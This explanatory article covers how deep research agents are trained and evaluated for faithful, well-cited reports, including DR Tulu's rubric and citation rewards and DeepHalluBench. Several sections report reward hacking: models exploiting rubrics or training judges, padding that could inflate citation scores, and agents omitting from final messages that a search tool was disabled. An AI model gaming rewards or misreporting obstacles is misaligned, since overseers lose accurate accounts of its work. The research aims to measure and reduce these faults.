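The revised version compares clusters of nearly equal relevance and still finds that agents ignored the smaller ones more often. This rules out relevance as the explanation, but large clusters still have more chances to be used because they contain more passages. Comparing single passages from small and large clusters would be a fairer test. The revision also weakens a related finding, since a greater variety of retrieved topics was associated with more ignored evidence in only three of the six agents.

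### What the benchmark can show about cause

DeepHalluBench evaluates finished systems, which differ in their base models, training, search engines, prompts and context limits. Outsiders cannot run OpenAI's agent as it was before reinforcement learning. If the agent makes up claims more often than it miscites them, the cause could be the reward, the way the product condenses pages, or something the base model already did. Chen and colleagues could attribute a change in their medical agent to the reward because they trained the same model in several ways, but DeepHalluBench has no such comparison.

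In a small experiment in the revised version, Zhan and colleagues replaced an agent's language model with a stronger one and left the rest of the system unchanged. The biases stayed about the same size, so they conclude that the biases come from the workflow rather than from a particular model. This is reasonable, although an effect that comes from counting clusters would also persist after a change of model.

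The benchmark uses tasks chosen because they provoke errors, so its percentages don't estimate error rates in ordinary use. For example, they don't show that a fifth of the claims in an overview of heat pumps would be bad. The products have also changed since January 2026.

### Error rates that the laboratories report

The companies' own figures are much lower, but they measure something different. OpenAI tested its GPT-5 series on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations and had another model check the answers. The first two rows below are from Aigazine's summary of the December 2025 results. The last is from *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that cites Mashable's coverage of OpenAI's documentation.

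| Reasoning models | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Responses with a major error | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| Average hallucination rate | 16.8% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

According to the blog post, GPT-5.2's rate was lower with web browsing, so the first two rows may show results with browsing and the last row results without it.

Even a low error rate per claim can make at least one error likely in a long report. If 0.8% of claims were wrong and the errors were independent, 55% of reports with 100 claims would contain at least one error (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). But the errors wouldn't be independent, because one false note can produce several false sentences. At the same error rate, fewer reports would then contain errors, but those that did would contain more.

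Later announcements mostly compare models instead of giving error rates. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol when tested on conversations in which users had reported a factual error. Such conversations are unusually error-prone, so OpenAI warns against reading the results as rates in normal use. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarised in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, reports the best results of any Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. None of these comparisons gives the share of false claims in a deep research report.

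The GPT-6 Astra card includes a test of an early failure that can spread. OpenAI gave the model a task that would normally need a search, disabled the search tool, and checked whether the model disclosed this in its final message. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The improvement may not last, since the GPT-6.2 models released in November were again more likely to leave out obstacles they had encountered.

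## Rewarding long reports by checklist

A reward can discourage errors in a report only if the grader can detect them. The grader can compare a short answer with a reference answer. A long report comparing two medicines has no single correct version, so its reward has to depend on someone's judgement.

Early systems relied on people to judge their answers. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) learned to answer questions using a web browser by training on contractors' demonstrations and their comparisons of answers. GopherCite, the system in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), wrote answers with quotes from documents it had retrieved, and its software forced each quote to match the document exactly. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotes supported it.

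Exact quotes prevent invented evidence, but a rater sees only the passages the model quoted. The next paragraph on the source page might contradict them, or the page might be wrong. The rater would have to redo part of the research to find out, which is impractical for thousands of long reports.

A rubric breaks this judgement into small questions that a judge model can answer. CaRR creates a rubric for short answers by splitting the question into facts. A request for a report rarely contains a list of facts to check, so the rubric has to come from another source.

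### How DR Tulu gets its first criteria

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, present the first fully open model trained directly to write long research reports. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 trajectories, most of them generated with GPT-5, then trained it with GRPO on about 9,000 questions, with eight reports per question.

A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each report a score J of 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion. With a weight w for each criterion, the report's score is

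S = Σ w_k · J_k / (sum of the positive weights)

Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights, so meeting one of them lowers the score.

Before training, a program runs a search for each question and collects the top ten results. A language model reads them and writes a rubric that stays in use throughout training. The agent doesn't see these results, so the rubric can test for facts that the agent has to find itself. About 4,000 of the questions already had rubrics, which the researchers kept.

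Basing the criteria on search results makes them more specific. Vague text can satisfy "the response should discuss benchmarks" more easily than "the response should mention benchmarks A and B." By the researchers' count, 56% of the criteria based on search results required specific facts, compared with 22% of those a model wrote from memory.

### How the rubric changes during training

At every training step, GPT-4.1 compares the eight reports on a question and the searches behind them, then proposes one to five new criteria. Positive criteria describe something useful that only the better reports contain, while negative ones describe faults, such as copying whole passages from sources to make the citations look precise.

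Suppose that the agent writes eight reports on the Hallam Ness lighthouse. Two of them mention that Morrow raised the tower after a shipwreck, four copy sentences from the heritage register, and all eight name Morrow as the architect. The program measures how much the scores on each new criterion vary:

| Criterion | Reports that meet it | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Copies sentences from the register (negative) | 4 of 8 | 0.50 |
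| Explains why Morrow raised the tower | 2 of 8 | 0.43 |
| Names Morrow as the architect | 8 of 8 | 0 |

The method discards any criterion with no variation, because GRPO learns only from differences within the group, and keeps the five that vary most. This uses the judge's time efficiently, but a criterion for a fact that only one report found has a standard deviation of 0.33, so it can be dropped in favor of five that divide the group more evenly. If no report found a fact, comparing the reports can't reveal it, and only the original search-based criteria might cover it.

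The changing rubric can also respond to faults that nobody expected. In a small test, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation. Some of its answers contained Python code instead of a survey. The initial rubric didn't mention code, but the new criteria penalised it, and these answers became less common.

### What the citation reward counts

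The judge that applies the rubric sees the question, the report and one criterion, but not the sources. A report that states the right fact from memory therefore scores as highly on that criterion as one that found it on a page. A separate citation reward deals with the sources:

citation reward = 0.6 · F + 0.4 · V

V is the share of cited identifiers that belong to text the agent retrieved. F is the average score of the report's claims. For each cited claim, a judge rates how fully the cited text supports it (r = 1, 0.5 or 0) and whether that text is relevant (p = 1 or 0), and the claim scores 2rp/(r + p), or 0 if both are 0. An uncited claim scores 1 if the judge decides it needs no citation, and 0 otherwise.

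Here is how a short report on the lighthouse might score:

| Claim | Citation | r | p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morrow designed the lighthouse | Heritage register | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Morrow came from Tarnby | Heritage register, which doesn't mention Tarnby | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The Sorrel flows through Tarnby | None | 0 | 1 | 0 |

F is 1/3 and V is 1, so the reward is 0.6 · 1/3 + 0.4 = 0.6, even though two of the three claims have no support. If the agent added two sentences that need no citation, such as "Lighthouses guide ships", F would rise to 3/5 and the reward to 0.76. The researchers don't report that the agent did this, and a rubric might penalise the padding. But under this formula, a report can score as better sourced without any new evidence.

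Two smaller rewards encourage correct formatting, including at least one citation, and up to three searches.

### What the training improved

The table gives scores out of 100 on four long-answer benchmarks. SQAv2 tests reviews of scientific literature and is the only one whose score directly includes citation quality.

| | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
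| Qwen3-8B with the same tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 |
| DR Tulu after fine-tuning | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 |

Reinforcement learning improved DR Tulu's scores on all four benchmarks. DR Tulu averaged 65.6 and OpenAI's agent 64.9, but OpenAI's agent scored higher on every benchmark except SQAv2. SQAv2 also accounts for about two thirds of DR Tulu's 15.6-point lead over Tongyi DeepResearch, the best earlier open model, which doesn't write citations and so gets no credit for them.

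On SQAv2, reinforcement learning raised citation precision by 25.2 points, citation recall by 20.0, coverage of the benchmark's rubric by 11.0, and answer precision by 7.8. A reward that checks citations can therefore greatly improve them. In contrast, Chen and colleagues found that rewarding only the right answer made a medical agent's citations worse. The improvement on SQAv2 is partly circular because training rewarded nearly the same quantities that the benchmark measures, although a different judge model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored the benchmark.

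Shao, Asai and colleagues also tested the agent on 47 expert questions about disease-causing gene variants. In a report on how a variant of the gene CACNA1A causes disease, the agent concluded that the variant probably makes a calcium channel overactive, and acknowledged that it had found no direct measurements for that variant. But it cited the same search result for both the claim that catalogues list the variant as pathogenic and the claim that they emphasise the need for laboratory tests. The second may be a sensible remark of the agent's own that the source doesn't contain, and a reader would have to open the source to check.

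### Which parts of the reward mattered

In one comparison, the researchers trained an earlier fine-tuned version for 500 steps with different fixed rubrics.

| Rubric | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 |
| Written from memory | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 |
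| Written from search results | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 |

Search-based rubrics did best overall, but with every kind of rubric, only the SQAv2 score clearly rose. The citation reward probably caused much of this early gain, since these runs used it and citations count toward the SQAv2 score. Scores on the other benchmarks rose with much longer training. For example, DR Tulu's HealthBench score rose from 42.2 after 1,000 steps to 52.8 after 4,000.

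Using only the initial search-based criteria lowered average performance by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. The agent did nearly as well when its own starting model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the criteria and judged the reports, averaging 58.3 after 1,000 steps, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models.

The evidence on the citation reward is mixed. The researchers continued one training run with and without it and found similar performance, so they credit the rubric for the gains. In the main run, they turned the citation reward off after 650 steps because it had levelled off and its many calls to the judge slowed training. They restored it at step 3,350 because the agent's citations had become worse, though they don't report by how much. The rubric alone apparently couldn't maintain citation quality for that long.

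The number of tool calls fell early in training, rose slowly, then fell again after thousands of steps. The researchers suggest that the agent first dropped unsuccessful behaviors it had learned in fine-tuning and later adapted to the limits on length and tool calls. So a rubric reward doesn't guarantee longer searches either.

### When the rubric misses the evidence

A rubric can test only for what its writer knew to include. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives this as its main objection to the usual practice of writing a rubric from the question, even with some search results to help. A question rarely shows what evidence exists, so the rubric may omit important points or demand facts with little support.

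The first fault discourages thorough research. Suppose the most important document on the lighthouse is an inquiry into the shipwreck, and no criterion mentions it. An agent that finds the inquiry scores no higher than one that doesn't, so it has no reason to look. The second fault encourages fabrication. Suppose a criterion requires "the year Morrow trained in Edinburgh", but Morrow never studied there. An agent that reports honestly loses the point, while one that makes up a year may win it, because the judge doesn't check sources.

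Zhu and colleagues gather evidence before writing the research request. A model starts from a broad topic, retrieves documents, and proposes narrower questions that the documents can answer. It repeats this up to three levels deep. The narrowest questions become the rubric's criteria, and each factual criterion is linked to the documents that support it. The model then writes a research request that covers the criteria. A second model checks each request against its rubric and revises or drops pairs that don't match. This left 9,064 of roughly 10,000 pairs.

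An 8B agent trained on these pairs performed about as well as DR Tulu on three benchmarks after 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues say DR Tulu needed about 13 times as many, although its final run took 27,000 GPU-hours, which would be 36 times as many. The rubrics aren't the only reason for the difference, because the agent also searched local collections during training, which avoids slow web services.

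Starting from the evidence works because researchers can write the request to fit the documents. But real users choose their own questions, and the best evidence may be in documents that nobody retrieved when writing the rubric.

### Higher scores for worse answers

An agent can exploit an incomplete rubric even when the grading is accurate. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three leading models to compare a model's medical answers from before and after training with a strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they weren't.

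The judges without a rubric have biases too, and the model wasn't a deep research agent. Still, a reversal this large suggests that the model learned to include what the rubric rewarded while its answers got worse in other ways.

An agent can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures this by grading answers twice, once with the judge used in training and once with a stronger judge from another model family. The share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met shows how far the agent has learned to exploit that judge. As a remedy, the paper proposes leaving out some criteria at random at each step, so that the agent never trains on the same rubric twice. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give the judge a known bias so that they can identify when a model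 starts to exploit it.

However, comparing two judges can't reveal a missing criterion, because both use the same rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such defects before training begins.

Shao, Asai and colleagues also found that the training runs with the highest reward weren't always the best on the benchmarks. They suspect that the benchmarks measure things the training rubrics left out, and that some agents had adapted to what the training judge scored highly.

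### Unsupported claims that arise in the writing

A finished report can also score well on a rubric despite containing false statements. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) scores agents on 230 financial questions, first by rubric alone and then with deductions for hallucinated claims. With the deductions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 7.58 points and fell from first place to fourth, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 0.27 and rose from fifth to first.

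Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, also found that strong deep research systems left out key evidence and credited claims to the wrong sources even when their rubric scores remained stable. The audit used, ClaimProbe, splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the system retrieved. It measures hallucination, attribution to the wrong source, citation quality, and how many of the necessary facts reached the report.

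Wu then replaced only the report-writing part of each system. The new writer, ClaimWriter, extracts facts from the sources and assigns them to sections of an outline. It then drafts each section from these facts, which stay linked to their sources. In the lighthouse case, ClaimWriter would have "Morrow came from Tarnby" linked to the biography before drafting, so it would be less likely to credit the fact to the heritage register.

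Across three existing systems, changing only the writer reduced hallucination by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5 and raised the recall of necessary facts by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, while overall report quality stayed about the same. Therefore, 62% to 78% of the original hallucination rate was avoidable without further research. The systems had already found adequate evidence for much of what they reported, but lost or distorted it while writing.

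*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors in AI-Q, a system in which several agents pass information to one another, by comparing each agent's output with its input. The orchestrator, which coordinates the other agents, introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of its errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes.

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), two models revised their reports without searching again. Their scores on expert-written rubrics rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points when they received evidence that the paper's checking program had collected, but by only 0.4 and 1.1 points when they received no extra material. Supplying all the documents that the reports already cited also helped. The reports had therefore cited documents without using some of their most relevant content. The gains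 also show that a good rubric can detect omitted evidence, even though the rubric scores in Wu's audit did not.

A better writer can't make up for thin research. ClaimProbe compares reports with the evidence retrieved, so it would not detect that the agent had missed a document, and it would not flag an error copied accurately from a bad page. Wu's experiment also doesn't show what caused the writing errors, which could come from training, the system's design, or the difficulty of condensing many pages into one report.

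### Rubrics and the appearance of good sourcing

Without rubrics, there would be few practical ways to reward the content of open-ended research reports. Rubrics can also guide the research itself. *Dr.Credit* (2026) uses a rubric to reward individual research steps. Its agent's reports scored 67.69 with a limit of eight turns, compared with 66.41 for a GRPO agent with twelve.

A rubric rewards a report for containing the right statements, which is easier than basing them on evidence. Adding a reward for citations helps only if the judge reads the cited text, since rewarding the number of citations would favour models that invent more of them. Even then, a small weight limits the reward's influence. Zhu and colleagues weight the rubric at 0.5 and citations at 0.2. If their citation score works like DR Tulu's, the lighthouse report with one supported claim out of three would lose only 0.08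 of a possible 1.0 for its citations.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that the main risk is shifting from isolated factual errors to reports that look scientific but have weak links between claims and evidence. They recommend testing agents on how easily a reader can trace each claim to its source and whether the report discloses conflicting evidence.

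Some developers already combine the two kinds of check. The deep research training in *Thomson* (2026) uses rubrics written by subject experts and also compares individual claims with the citations in the same paragraph. But extracting the claims takes a lot of computation, because every report requires several calls to a judge model.
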